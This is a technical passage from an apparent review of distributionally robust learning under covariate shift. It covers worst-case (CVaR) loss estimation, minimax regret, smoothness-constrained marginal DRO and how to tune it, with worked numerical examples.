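| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

The four models had nearly the same accuracy on past data. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on that data, but the lowest overall accuracy on later images. Li and colleagues estimated each model's worst-case loss on the past images, with Z as the metadata of each image, such as its location and cloud cover. CLIP WiSE-FT had a substantially lower worst-case loss than the other three models, and the gap widened as α fell. It was also the most accurate model on the later images, both overall and in Africa, where all four were least accurate.

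The result is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would be, because earlier work had already found CLIP unusually robust, and Li and colleagues included it for that reason. There were only four models and one change over time, so the ranking could have been right by chance. The models are also old, so the study is better evidence about the method than about current image classifiers.

Li and colleagues also tried adding the true category to Z, because some categories are much harder than others. This raised the worst-case loss considerably for every model. Adding the category also allows the mix of categories to change, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift. They also tried replacing the category with a numerical representation of its text description, so the regression could pool information across categories with similar meanings.

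Evaluations of language models now use tail averages too. *SHARP* (2026) computes a risk score for a model on each prompt and compares models mainly by the average score over the worst 5% of prompts. This average is the CVaR of the scores, computed without regression or correction. If a prompt's score varies between responses, using a single response per prompt would bias the tail average upwards, as using a single label per input does. However, an evaluator can easily get replicates by running the same prompt many times.

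### Treatment effects and policies

The corrected estimator of Li and colleagues comes from a problem about experiments. A treatment may work on average in the people studied and still fail in a population with a different mix. Jeong and Namkoong define the worst-case treatment effect as the least favourable average effect over all subpopulations with a share of at least α. The CVaR formula is the same, with the effect of treatment given a person's characteristics in place of μ.

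Estimation is harder because nobody is observed both with and without the treatment. Jeong and Namkoong fit separate outcome models for treated and untreated people. They also model the probability of receiving treatment, and their correction divides by that probability. They prove that no regular estimator can have a smaller variance than theirs in large samples. The variance also determines how large a study has to be. Detecting a worst-case effect of size ε with 80% power in a test at the 5% level requires about 6.2 · σ²/ε² participants, where σ² usually rises as α falls.

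In US survey data from 2009, Jeong and Namkoong found that enrolling in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, increased doctor visits on average. This average effect was significant at the 99% level, but the worst-case effect was already insignificant at α = 0.8. In later years, as the population changed, the average effect also lost significance. By contrast, in a survey experiment with 20,783 responses, people were more likely to say that the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and this effect remained significant at α = 0.2. Different regression methods gave estimates of the effect for particular kinds of people that varied by a factor of up to 25, but their worst-case estimates were similar.

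Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, estimates the smallest covariate shift that would overturn a claim such as "the average effect is positive". Like the certificate α*, this measures how large a shift a conclusion can withstand, rather than the worst case under a shift of fixed size. Spini measures the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence and estimates it with a debiased method. Of the effects Spini examined from a health insurance experiment in Oregon, the one on outpatient visits was the most robust.

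Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, goes a step further and chooses whom to treat, looking for the rule that does best under the worst covariate shift in an f-divergence ball or a CVaR set. The gap between the learned rule and the best one shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/2), or faster for two of the divergences if few people have treatment effects close to zero. In simulations based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, robust rules did better than ordinary ones when the test counties differed from the training counties. One possible weakness is that the adversary in Mandal's first algorithm reweights individual scores, which still contain the noise in each person's outcome. It might therefore give more weight to people whose outcomes were bad by chance, as a joint adversary does.

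### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Over-smoothing is the hardest problem to notice. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a regularised regression can smooth over rare regions with high loss and so understate the worst case. Suppose a model is wrong on 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and on 10% of everybody else. If the regression misses this group and selects a random 5% of the population instead, the corrected estimate at α = 0.05 will be about 12.5%, the population average. With 10,000 examples, the 95% interval would run from roughly 10% to 15%, although the true worst case is 60%. The interval accounts for sampling error, but it is valid only if the regression has found approximately the right group.

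Running several regression methods with different amounts of smoothing helps the auditor find the worst group. Each corrected estimate is approximately the loss of a real group, so a clearly higher estimate from one method shows that the others missed a group with higher loss. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates introduces a new upward bias, so the auditor should measure the chosen group's loss again on fresh data. A large correction means that the regression predicted losses poorly on the group it flagged.

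A wide interval at small α is easier to notice. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.005, an error rate of 40% in the worst group has a standard error of about 7 points. Jeong and Namkoong expect their own estimates to become unstable too when α is very small.

The true worst-case loss never rises as α increases, but the corrected estimate can, because the regression flags a different group at each α. Suppose the estimate is 30% at α = 0.05 and 34% at α = 0.10. The 5% of people added at α = 0.10 must have a loss of about 38%, so the regression ranked them below a group on which the model does better. If the rise is too large to be sampling error, the regression is ranking people badly. The plug-in estimate never rises with α, so Li and colleagues can search it efficiently for the certificate α*. However, their α* therefore omits the correction and has whatever bias the plug-in has.

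## Checking whether robust training can change the model

A model's worst-case loss can be high even when no other model in the class would do better. If one model in the class has the lowest conditional risk at every input, ordinary training finds it given unlimited data, and training against a marginal set cannot improve on it.

### A model that is best at every input

Write μ_θ(x) for the conditional risk of model θ at input x. Suppose the class contains a model θ* for which

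μ_θ*(x) ≤ μ_θ(x) for every input x and every θ in the class

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, call this pointwise domination. Averaging both sides over any input distribution Q gives E_Q[μ_θ*(X)] ≤ E_Q[μ_θ(X)]. So θ* has the lowest expected loss under every covariate shift, and therefore the lowest worst-case loss for any α.

With unlimited data, ERM finds θ* or a model that is just as good. If θ also minimises the average loss, then E[μ_θ(X) − μ_θ*(X)] = 0. The difference is never negative, so it is zero except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero, and reweighting cannot give that set positive probability. But a model can match the worst-case loss of θ* and still be worse on inputs that the adversary leaves out, so robust training may return a model that ERM would not.

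For squared loss, the model that is best at every input predicts the mean label E[Y | X = x]. For log loss, it gives the true label probabilities. Statisticians call a model class well specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and labels. In that case, robust training over a marginal set can help only by compensating for limited data or regularisation. (The argument requires P(y | x) to stay fixed, so it does not cover core attributes that affect the label and that the model never receives.)

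### The joint set changes even an unrestricted model

Suppose every example has the same input, and the label is 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%. The model may predict any number t. The loss is the squared error, and α = 0.2.

In marginal DRO the adversary has only one input to weight, so it can change nothing. The expected loss is

0.9t² + 0.1(10 − t)² = t² − 2t + 10

which is lowest at t = 1, the mean label, where it equals 9.

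In joint DRO no weight can exceed 5, so the adversary can raise the share of the label 10 from 10% to 50%. It does this whenever t is below 5, because the label 10 then has the larger loss. The worst case is

0.5t² + 0.5(10 − t)² = (t − 5)² + 25

which falls as t rises towards 5. Above 5, the label 0 has the larger loss, and the adversary can give it all the weight. The worst case is then t², which is more than 25. Joint DRO therefore predicts 5.

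Changing the prediction from 1 to 5 lowers the joint worst case from 41 to 25 but raises the average squared error from 9 to 25. More data or a richer model would not help, because the model could already predict any number. Predicting 5 makes sense only if the population might contain a hidden fifth in which half the labels are 10.

### Limited model classes

A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and ERM tends to put large errors where there are few examples. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) assumes that some model in the class is within ε of the mean label at every input. It shows that even with unlimited data, ERM may choose another model, whose squared error under a covariate shift is close to ε² times the largest density ratio. For subpopulations with a share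 of at least α, the largest ratio is 1/α, so the error can be close to ε²/α.

For example, suppose α = 0.1 and one model is off by 0.1 at every input, while another is exactly right for 90% of the population and off by 0.31 for the rest. Their average squared errors, leaving out label noise, are 0.0100 and 0.0096, so ERM picks the second. But the second model's squared error in its worst-served tenth is 0.096, almost ten times that of the first. Marginal DRO would pick the first, provided the labels are equally noisy everywhere.

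Wen and colleagues propose a test for whether the limits of a model class matter. The test compares the worst-case losses of two models, one trained by ERM and the other trained against the chosen set of covariate shifts. If some model were optimal under every shift in the set, the ERM model would be too, and the two losses would be equal. This holds when the original distribution lies in the interior of the set. The difference in expected loss between the ERM model and the optimal one is linear in the adversary's weights, never negative, and zero for the original distribution, so it must be zero throughout the set.

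A clear gap between the losses shows that no single model is best under all the shifts. Equal losses suggest, but do not prove, that one model is best under all of them. Wen and colleagues call the exceptions contrived and found none in their experiments.

They tried the test on simulated data and ten real datasets. Their adversary's weights were built from smooth bumps over the input space, so it could not easily single out individual examples with unusually noisy labels. On the simulated data, the gap between the two worst-case losses was close to zero when the true relation was linear, but clear when it was cubic. For linear models on the real data, the gap was significant only on a liver disease dataset and a car fuel economy dataset. It was no longer significant with more flexible models, so using a more flexible model was an alternative to correcting for the shift.

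They also reweighted the training data to resemble unlabelled test inputs. This reduced test loss on the two datasets that the test had flagged. On the others, it did not significantly reduce the loss and sometimes increased it.

However, the outcome depends heavily on the adversary. Wen and colleagues chose one of medium strength to separate the datasets, noting that every real dataset would fail against a strong enough adversary and none would fail against a weak one. A developer should therefore run the test with the same α and shifting variables as the final guarantee.

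### Finite data and regularisation

Limited data alone is a weak reason for robust training if the model is simple and well specified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, which is ERM with log loss. They prove that, for a broad range of models with a fixed number of parameters, no method can beat it under covariate shift by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Its excess loss is of order

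Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the original and shifted populations. They measure how much information an example provides about each parameter. In linear regression with d coefficients, shifting to a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the original population can raise the trace from d to at most d/α. For 20 coefficients, α = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the excess loss is on the order of 0.02.

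Robust training has more room to improve on ERM when the model is flexible. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work proving that ERM is suboptimal under covariate shift for a broad class of smooth functions. Flexible models also need regularisation, which can affect small groups more than large ones.

Suppose a model has one parameter for each of two groups and is fitted with a ridge penalty of 50, which multiplies an estimate based on total weight W by W/(W + 50). With 950 examples from the majority and 50 from the minority, the majority's estimate shrinks by 5% and the minority's by 50%. If robust training raises the minority's total weight to 200 and lowers the majority's to 800, the majority's estimate shrinks by 6% and the minority's by 20%. Robust training can therefore help the minority even when the model class contains the right model. A smaller penalty on the minority's parameter or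 more data from the minority can also help.

### Training losses near zero

Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. If every training loss is at most ε, every reweighted average of those losses is also at most ε. With an average training loss of 0.001 and α = 0.1, even the joint worst case on the training data is at most 0.01. The loss on new members of a small group may be far higher, but the training objective barely reflects it. Training losses also don't measure the conditional risk μ, because a network that has memorised noisy labels has zero training loss even at inputs where μ is high.

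Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the adversary's weights may then have no lasting effect. Take a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters:

θ ← θ − (step size) · Σᵢ qᵢ xᵢ (prediction for xᵢ − yᵢ)

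The weights qᵢ change how each step combines the training inputs, but the step stays within their span. If the inputs are linearly independent, training from a given start can reach only one model that fits all the labels exactly. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore produces the same final model as ERM, though the weights affect the path and speed of training.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, provided that the weight on every example settles at a positive value. An adversary that follows the CVaR formula gives many examples zero weight, so it may not meet this condition. For linear classifiers with log loss, they show that the weights also do not affect the final decision boundary.

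Regularisation helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In the wide-network theorem for squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. In a small experiment with six images of digits, ERM and two reweighting methods produced the same final model under a weak penalty, but three different models when the penalty was a hundred times stronger.

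Strong regularisation is still the usual advice. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) both recount earlier findings on group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among several labelled groups. The method did well on new data when strong regularisation kept the training losses from vanishing. The second paper also lists early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the minority's examples. Zhai and colleagues caution that, even with early stopping, robust methods did not significantly beat ERM in comparisons on real applications.

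Another approach uses held-out losses as the signal. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) fits only the network's last layer to the training data. It chooses the adversary's strength and the earlier layers to minimise the worst group's loss on held-out data. This needs group labels in the held-out data, which developers lack when the subpopulations are hidden. Because most of the network learns from the held-out data, an audit also needs a third dataset. Duchi and Namkoong's simpler suggestion is to split held-out data into deliberately dissimilar parts, for example by label, and use them to choose the robustness settings.

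### Noise that no model can remove

Even in marginal DRO, the adversary can select inputs where everybody's outcome is hard to predict. For squared loss and a model f,

μ(x) = (f(x) − E[Y | X = x])² + Var(Y | X = x)

Only the first term depends on the model. If the second term is large in some region, as on the noisy side of the earlier regression example, the adversary can put its weight there even when no model would do better in that region.

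We can restate an example from Agarwal and Zhang's *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) with two regions of equal size. The label is always 0.1 in region A, and it is 0 or 1 with equal probability in region B. The model must predict the same number in both regions, either 0.3 or 0.6. Regret is the model's loss in a region minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves there.

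| Prediction | Loss in A | Loss in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, the adversary can select either region. Marginal DRO picks 0.6, because its worst loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. That saves 0.03 in region B and costs 0.21 in region A. ERM would have picked 0.3. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst-case regret instead:

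minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒰 of { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] − min over θ′ of E_Q[ℓ(θ′; X, Y)] }

Minimax regret also selects 0.3, with a worst regret of 0.03. If some model is best at every input, it has zero regret under every covariate shift, so minimax regret selects a model that is optimal under all of them.

The subtracted term is hard to estimate because every Q has its own best model. For the marginal set, exchanging the order of the maximisations shows that the worst-case regret of θ is the largest CVaR of μ_θ(X) − μ_θ′(X) over all competing models θ′. An analyst therefore has to estimate differences in conditional risk for a whole class of models. Agarwal and Zhang avoid this by assuming a finite list of possible weight functions and training a separate reference model for each. Their algorithm then retrains the main model in every round, and they suggest about n² rounds for n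 examples, so it is practical only for small models and short lists. They name covariate shift as a case that needs further work.

Regret has a statistical advantage because subtracting two models' losses cancels most of the noise they share. For squared loss and a convex model class, Agarwal and Zhang prove that sampling adds an error of order 1/(αn) to the regret when the best achievable worst-case regret is zero. They also show that the worst-case loss of DRO can converge no faster than 1/√n.

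Low regret is not always the better goal. In another of their examples, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 under two distributions, and a second has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The second seems clearly preferable. But adding a third model with losses of 0 and 1 lowers the benchmark under the first distribution to 0. The three models' worst regrets are then 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60, so minimax regret selects the first model.

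The loss of always predicting zero is a reference that takes less computation. *Maximin effects* methods, which *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* discusses, maximise the smallest improvement over it. In the two-region example, with any prediction allowed, these methods give 0.1, which fits region A and ignores region B. Marginal DRO gives 0.5 and ignores region A, while minimax regret gives 0.3. The same paper warns that subtracting a reference loss may not remove all the noise when groups are recorded environments, because the residual variance can depend on the model if the spread of the inputs differs between environments.

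*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compares the two goals for transport sets. DRO achieves the best possible rate of regret when shifts are very small. When shifts are larger, its regret can exceed the best possible by factors that depend on the dimension, while minimax regret still achieves the best rate.

### Deciding whether to train robustly

A developer can check the likely benefit before building a robust training method:

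1. Train by ERM and estimate the worst-case loss on held-out data. If it is acceptable, stop.
2. Train another model with most of the weight on the worst group, and compare the two on new members of that group. A large improvement shows that there is regret to remove. A small one is inconclusive, because the group may have too few examples to train on.
3. Try a richer model with ordinary training. If it does well both on the group and elsewhere, use it.
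4. If the conflict remains, train robustly and compare the result with ERM on data that neither model has used.

| Finding | What is likely to help |
|---|---|
| The group's own model does better there but worse elsewhere, and the model has to stay simple | Robust training |
| A richer model does well on both | The richer model |
| The group's training loss is near zero but its held-out loss is high | More data from the group, or stronger regularisation |
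| The group's held-out loss keeps falling as its sample grows | More data from the group |
| Flexible models with plenty of data do no better, and replicate labels disagree | More informative inputs |
| Noise differs greatly between regions, and one model must serve them all | Minimax regret, if the reference losses can be estimated |

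## Training a model against the worst covariate shift

An audit requires estimating the conditional risk μ(x) of one finished model. In training, every update of the parameters θ changes the loss on every example and therefore changes μ(x), so an estimate from the previous step is out of date.

### Why the audit method does not carry over

The corrected estimator of Li and colleagues fits a regression that predicts the loss from the core attributes. A training run with 10,000 steps would need 10,000 such regressions. Training would also favor models whose risk the regressions underestimate.

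The difficulty is that the training problem has one average inside another:

minimise over θ and η: E[ ( E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X] − η )₊ ] / α + η

Problems of this kind are called *conditional stochastic optimisation*. *Sample Complexity of Sample Average Approximation for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2019) works out how much data they need, assuming that one can draw from the inner distribution, which here means collecting replicate labels. Dai, He and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Conditional Distributions via Dual Embeddings*, report that plain averaging needs about 1/t² inputs with 1/t² draws each for an error of t. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 takes 400 inputs with 400 labels each, or 160,000 labels in total.

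### Replacing the conditional risk with a weight function

Duchi and colleagues remove the inner average. For any number t, the positive part (t)₊ is the largest value of h·t over h between 0 and 1, because the best h is 1 when t is positive and 0 when it is negative. Choosing the best h separately at each input gives

E[(μ(X) − η)₊] = sup over functions h from inputs to [0, 1] of E[h(X)(μ(X) − η)]

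All the labels of an input share the same h(X), so E[h(X)μ(X)] equals E[h(X)ℓ(θ; X, Y)]. The conditional risk therefore drops out:

worst-case loss = min over η of { (1/α) · sup over h of E[h(X)(ℓ(θ; X, Y) − η)] + η }

For any fixed h, the expectation is now an ordinary average over input–label pairs, so a dataset with one label per input is enough to estimate it. At the best η, h(x) is the probability that somebody with input x belongs to the worst group.

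Dai and colleagues use the same step for a wider family of problems that apply a convex function to a conditional average. They replace the average of many separate maximisations with one maximisation over functions. Under mild conditions, this cuts the required sample size from order 1/t⁴ to order 1/t². They rely on the best function being continuous, which holds when the outer convex function is smooth. Their rate does not directly apply here because the positive part has a kink at η, which makes the best h jump from 0 to 1 as the risk crosses the cut-off.

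### What happens on a finite sample

Suppose we replace the expectation by an average over n training examples and still let h be any function. If no two examples have the same input, h can take a different value at each one, and

sup over h of (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ)(ℓᵢ − η) = (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − η)₊

The right-hand side is the objective of joint DRO.

More data does not help if the inputs are continuous, because new examples also have new inputs. For the earlier classifier with a 28% error rate at every input, the objective above gives 100% at α = 0.2 on any large sample.

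The problem does not arise if the weights depend only on a core attribute with few values, such as country. If each country has 1,000 examples, h has to give every example from the same country the same weight, so their noise mostly averages out. For richer inputs, some rule has to link the weights of examples that are similar but not identical.

### Three ways to keep the weights smooth

Duchi and colleagues try three classes of weight function.

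In the kernel class, h is a sum of bumps centred on data points. Functions of this form belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the class caps a norm that measures how sharply they vary. The bounded Hölder class caps the change in h between any two inputs at (L‖x − x′‖)^(p−1), where L sets how fast h may change and p lies between 1 and 2. With p = 2, h can change by at most L per unit of distance. In both classes, h stays between 0 and 1.

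Both classes leave out some weight functions, so with unlimited data they give a value at or below the true worst-case loss. They can miss groups with sharp borders. For example, if the input is age in decades and L = 1, the set contains a group whose membership probability rises steadily from 0 at age 60 to 1 at age 70, but not the group of everybody over 65. Duchi and colleagues prove that, for p = 2, the bounded Hölder class covers every large enough group whose density ratio changes by at most L per unit of distance.

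The L^p Hölder class combines the Hölder condition with the softer size limit, which caps an average power of the density ratio and gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two work well together because the best weight under the softer limit is proportional to (μ(x) − η)₊^(p−1). With p = 2, this weight rises in proportion to the excess risk instead of jumping at the cut-off, so it is smooth whenever μ is. If μ changes by at most L per unit of distance, adding the Hölder condition loses almost nothing, and the result is still an upper bound.

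| Class | Value with unlimited data | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | At or below the worst-case loss | Least affected by extra dimensions, but the highest loss overall |
| Bounded Hölder | At or below the worst-case loss | Good when α matched the test group's size, poor when it did not |
| L^p Hölder | At or above it, if μ is smooth enough | Good in both cases |

The simulations used the regression problem with a noiseless 15% minority and added irrelevant inputs to make it harder. With 5,000 examples and 2 to 50 dimensions, the kernel method deteriorated least as dimensions were added, but both Hölder methods had lower worst-case loss. In one dimension, both Hölder methods came close to the best possible model as the sample grew, while the kernel method's loss stayed high. Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels performed similarly.

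Duchi and colleagues chose the L^p Hölder class because of these results, and say that theory gave little guidance beforehand. Even with unlimited data, this class approaches only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the bounded Hölder class can approach the exact worst-case loss as the sample and L grow.

### The estimator

With p = 2, the method solves

minimise over θ, η and B ≥ 0: (1/α) · max{ R̂(θ, η, B), ε } + η

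where

R̂ = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η)₊² ) + (L/(εn²)) Σᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ

B is a table with a row and a column for every training example, and Bᵢⱼ/n is the amount of loss moved from example i to example j. Each move leaves the total loss unchanged but adds a penalty proportional to the distance between the two inputs. The square root measures how far the losses still exceed η after the moves.

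These moves come from the constraints on the adversary, which limit how much the weights of any two examples may differ. Bᵢⱼ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on examples i and j. Minimising over B gives the same value as maximising over smooth weights.

Moving loss helps when a high-loss example has low-loss neighbours. The neighbours can take on the excess and stay below η, and the penalty for moving it is small because they are close. In a region where most losses are high, the excess has nowhere nearby to go, so it remains. Moving loss therefore cancels most of the high losses due to noise but leaves consistently high losses in place.

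Dividing by an excess risk close to zero would make the best weights change too steeply for the smoothness condition. The small constant ε prevents this by setting a floor on the divisor, and it raises the value by at most ε/α. Duchi and colleagues also have a variant for hidden confounders, which adds a fixed penalty to every move.

If the loss is convex in θ, as for linear regression with absolute error, the objective is jointly convex in θ, η and B, and subgradient descent can find the global minimum. Each update of θ is a step of weighted ERM, with each example weighted in proportion to its remaining excess over η. For neural networks, the objective is not convex in θ, so subgradient descent may not find the global minimum.

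(For p below 2, the formula as printed has an extra factor of p − 1 inside the root. Hölder's inequality does not produce this factor, and anyone implementing the method should leave it out. At p = 2 it equals 1.)

### Smoothing on three points

Suppose we have three examples, A, B and C, with a single input, and we hold η at 0.5 and L/ε at 1. A and B are nearly identical, but A has a loss of 1 and B has a loss of 0. C is far from both and has a loss of 0.8.

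| Example | Input | Loss | Loss after smoothing | Share of weight, joint DRO | Share of weight, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.517 | 62% | 5% |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.483 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 38% | 95% |

Without smoothing, the excesses over η are 0.5, 0 and 0.3, so R̂ = √((0.25 + 0.09)/3) ≈ 0.337, and A gets most of the weight.

With smoothing, it is worth moving 0.483 of A's loss to B, which leaves A only 0.017 above the cut-off and keeps B below it. The move adds a penalty of 0.483 × 0.1/3 = 0.016. Moving loss from C to B would add 19 times as large a penalty per unit, which would exceed the benefit. R̂ is now 0.174 + 0.016 = 0.190, and nearly all the weight is on C.

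As L grows, the method changes from ERM to joint DRO with the soft size limit. At L = 0, moving loss carries no penalty, so all three losses become 0.6, their average. R̂ falls to 0.1, the weights are equal, and training is the same as ERM. Once L/ε reaches about 15, moving loss even from A to B adds more to the objective than it removes, so B is zero everywhere and training is the same as joint DRO.

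C keeps its loss only because it has no neighbours. Its label may be just as unlucky as A's, but the data contain no similar examples to compare it with. In high dimensions, most examples lack close neighbours, as C does.

### Guarantees, and what they mean in numbers

Duchi and colleagues prove that the trained model's worst-case loss is close to the lowest achievable value of the L^p bound, with a gap from sampling of order

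n^(−(p−1)/(d+1))

where d is the number of input dimensions. With p = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/11, so halving this gap takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much data. With d = 2 it takes 8 times as much, and with d = 50 about 2 × 10¹⁵ times. ERM and joint DRO have rates of n^(−1/2) or better, so 4 times as much data is enough for them.

The slow rate comes from the distance between neighbours. If 10,000 examples fill a ten-dimensional cube evenly, neighbours are about 0.4 of the cube's side apart. Halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

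The figure of 2,000 also assumes a fixed ε, which leaves an error of up to ε/α however large the sample is. A smaller ε reduces this error but increases the sampling term, whose constant grows like 1/ε² when p = 2. Balancing the two gives an overall rate of n^(−1/(3(d+1))), which is even slower.

Duchi and colleagues prove a one-sided guarantee with a much smaller error. The computed objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, up to an error of order n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Ruling out a value that is too low is easier because it involves only one weight function. The adversary's best smooth h for the population is also available on the sample, and its sample average converges quickly. To rule out a value that is too high, one would have to show that no smooth function fits the noise, which is false in high dimensions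 because there are so many such functions.

A developer can therefore trust a low value of the objective more than a high one, which may come from a group the model serves badly or from noise that smoothing did not remove. Because of this noise, training can also produce the wrong model.

In simulations the method did far better than the two-sided rate suggests. Duchi and colleagues trained it with α = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5%. With up to 10 dimensions, it was substantially better than ERM and joint DRO once it had about 500 examples. With 50 dimensions, it did worse than joint DRO only at the smallest sample size, 100 examples, and it did better than both methods beyond 1,000. But only one input mattered in this problem, and the tuning relied on replicate labels, so results on real data could be much less favourable.

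Claims of faster rates should be checked for the collapse described above. Mandal states a rate of about n^(−1/2) for treatment rules, but the adversary in that algorithm weights each person's noisy score separately, with no smoothness condition, so the result does not show that the marginal problem can be solved that fast. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* avoids the collapse without a smoothness condition because its adversary weights whole recorded environments, but it does not protect hidden subpopulations.

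### The trade-off in p

A value of p near 1 brings the upper bound closer to the true worst-case loss but slows down learning. Suppose that 4% of the population has a conditional risk 0.5 above the cut-off, and nobody else is above it. The average excess, which the exact formula uses, is 0.02. For a fixed cut-off and ten input dimensions, the bound replaces it with the following values:

| p | Value used in place of 0.02 | Data needed to halve the sampling gap |
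|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 2,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.058 | 4 million times as much |
| 1.2 | 0.034 | 4 × 10¹⁶ times as much |

p = 2 also worked best in the simulations, and performance generally got worse as p approached 1. Duchi and colleagues use p = 2 for marginal DRO in their experiments on real data.

### Computing cost

B has n² entries, which is 100 million for 10,000 examples. At eight bytes each, they take 800 megabytes, not counting the gradients. A million examples would take 8 terabytes, while ERM and joint DRO have no comparable memory requirement.

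*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library with 14 distributionally robust methods, including marginal DRO. The library processes constraints in batches and uses approximations, which cut marginal DRO's average running time from 40.8 seconds to 0.14 seconds at 1,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, the time fell from more than two hours to 2.7 seconds. Liu and colleagues describe the solutions as near-exact. Their exact solvers cover linear and kernel models.

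Another way to save memory is to allow moves only between each example and its 20 nearest neighbours, which leaves 200,000 entries in B for 10,000 examples. Forbidding some moves cannot lower the minimum over B, and forbidding all of them gives the joint objective, so the result lies between the full marginal objective and the joint one. For p = 2, loss can still move further through a chain of neighbours, with a penalty that depends on the length of the chain.

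### Setting L/ε, α and p

Duchi and colleagues treat L/ε as a single setting and choose it using held-out data. They could not use the training objective for this, because a larger L gives the adversary more freedom and never lowers the objective. Minimising over L would always give L = 0, which is ERM.

One practical way to choose L/ε is to train a model at each of several values, spaced by factors of 10, and compare the models' worst-case losses on held-out data. With replicate labels, the plug-in estimate can measure these losses. Without them, the corrected estimator of Li and colleagues is an alternative, because each model is fixed before it is tested. The final audit then needs data that was not used to choose the model. A coarse grid may be enough, because marginal DRO beat joint DRO in the simulations across several orders of magnitude of L/ε.

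The right value of L/ε depends on the units of the inputs. Measuring every input in millimetres instead of metres multiplies all distances by 1,000, so L/ε must be divided by 1,000. If one input has a much larger scale than the others, it alone determines which examples count as neighbours. Developers should therefore put the inputs on comparable scales first, or measure distance in a representation where nearby examples have similar risks.

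The choice of α starts from the share of the smallest group that needs protection. With p = 2, α can be larger than that share, because the soft limit covers groups down to α². Setting α lower than necessary can make the weights so uneven that n examples provide only as much information as α²n equally weighted ones. With 10,000 examples, that is 900 at α = 0.3 but only 25 at α = 0.05.

The fitted weights and a comparison with ERM and joint DRO reveal most mistakes:

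| Setting | Signs that it is too low | Signs that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| L/ε | Weights are nearly equal, and the model is close to the ERM model | Near neighbours get very different weights, and the model is close to the joint DRO model |
| α | A few examples carry most of the weight, average loss rises, and the model changes a lot between random halves of the data | The model hardly differs from ERM, and small groups still have high held-out loss |
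| p | Results vary between samples and improve slowly with more data | A few inputs with extreme risk dominate, and the objective is far above the held-out worst-case loss |

The objective can also be far above the held-out worst-case loss because L/ε is too high and the adversary is fitting noise. Lowering L/ε while keeping p = 2 is the easier first test. If the held-out worst-case loss does not improve, the gap is probably due to a loose L^p bound, and a slightly smaller p is worth testing if the inputs have few dimensions.

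## What robust training has achieved, and methods that scale

Duchi and colleagues compared marginal DRO with ERM and joint DRO on simulated data and three small real datasets. Marginal DRO usually did best on the examples where ERM did worst. For larger models, other researchers have restricted the adversary in ways that take less computation, such as using topics, clusters or a second model that assigns the weights. Most of these methods let the labels influence the weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about marginal DRO.

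### Simulations, word similarity and wine

In the simulations described earlier, marginal DRO beat both baselines on the worst 5% once it had more than about 1,000 examples, even with 50 input dimensions. The inputs were uniformly distributed, which is the hardest case for the theory because samples then converge to the population most slowly.

The word-similarity data came from WS353, in which 13 people rated the similarity of pairs of words from 0 to 10. The model predicted each rating from the difference between the two words' GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used in text. Duchi and colleagues trained on 1,989 individual ratings with α = 0.3, then measured how far the predictions were from the average human rating.

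All the methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5% of word pairs, ERM's predictions were nearly random. Joint DRO cut the error there by almost half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

This dataset suits marginal DRO unusually well because its repeated ratings give it two advantages over a dataset with one label per input. Since 1,989 is 13 × 153, the training data probably contained all 13 ratings for each of 153 word pairs. Ratings of the same pair are at distance zero, so marginal DRO averages them without a penalty and doesn't need to be given the grouping. Duchi and colleagues also used the repeated ratings to tune L/ε.

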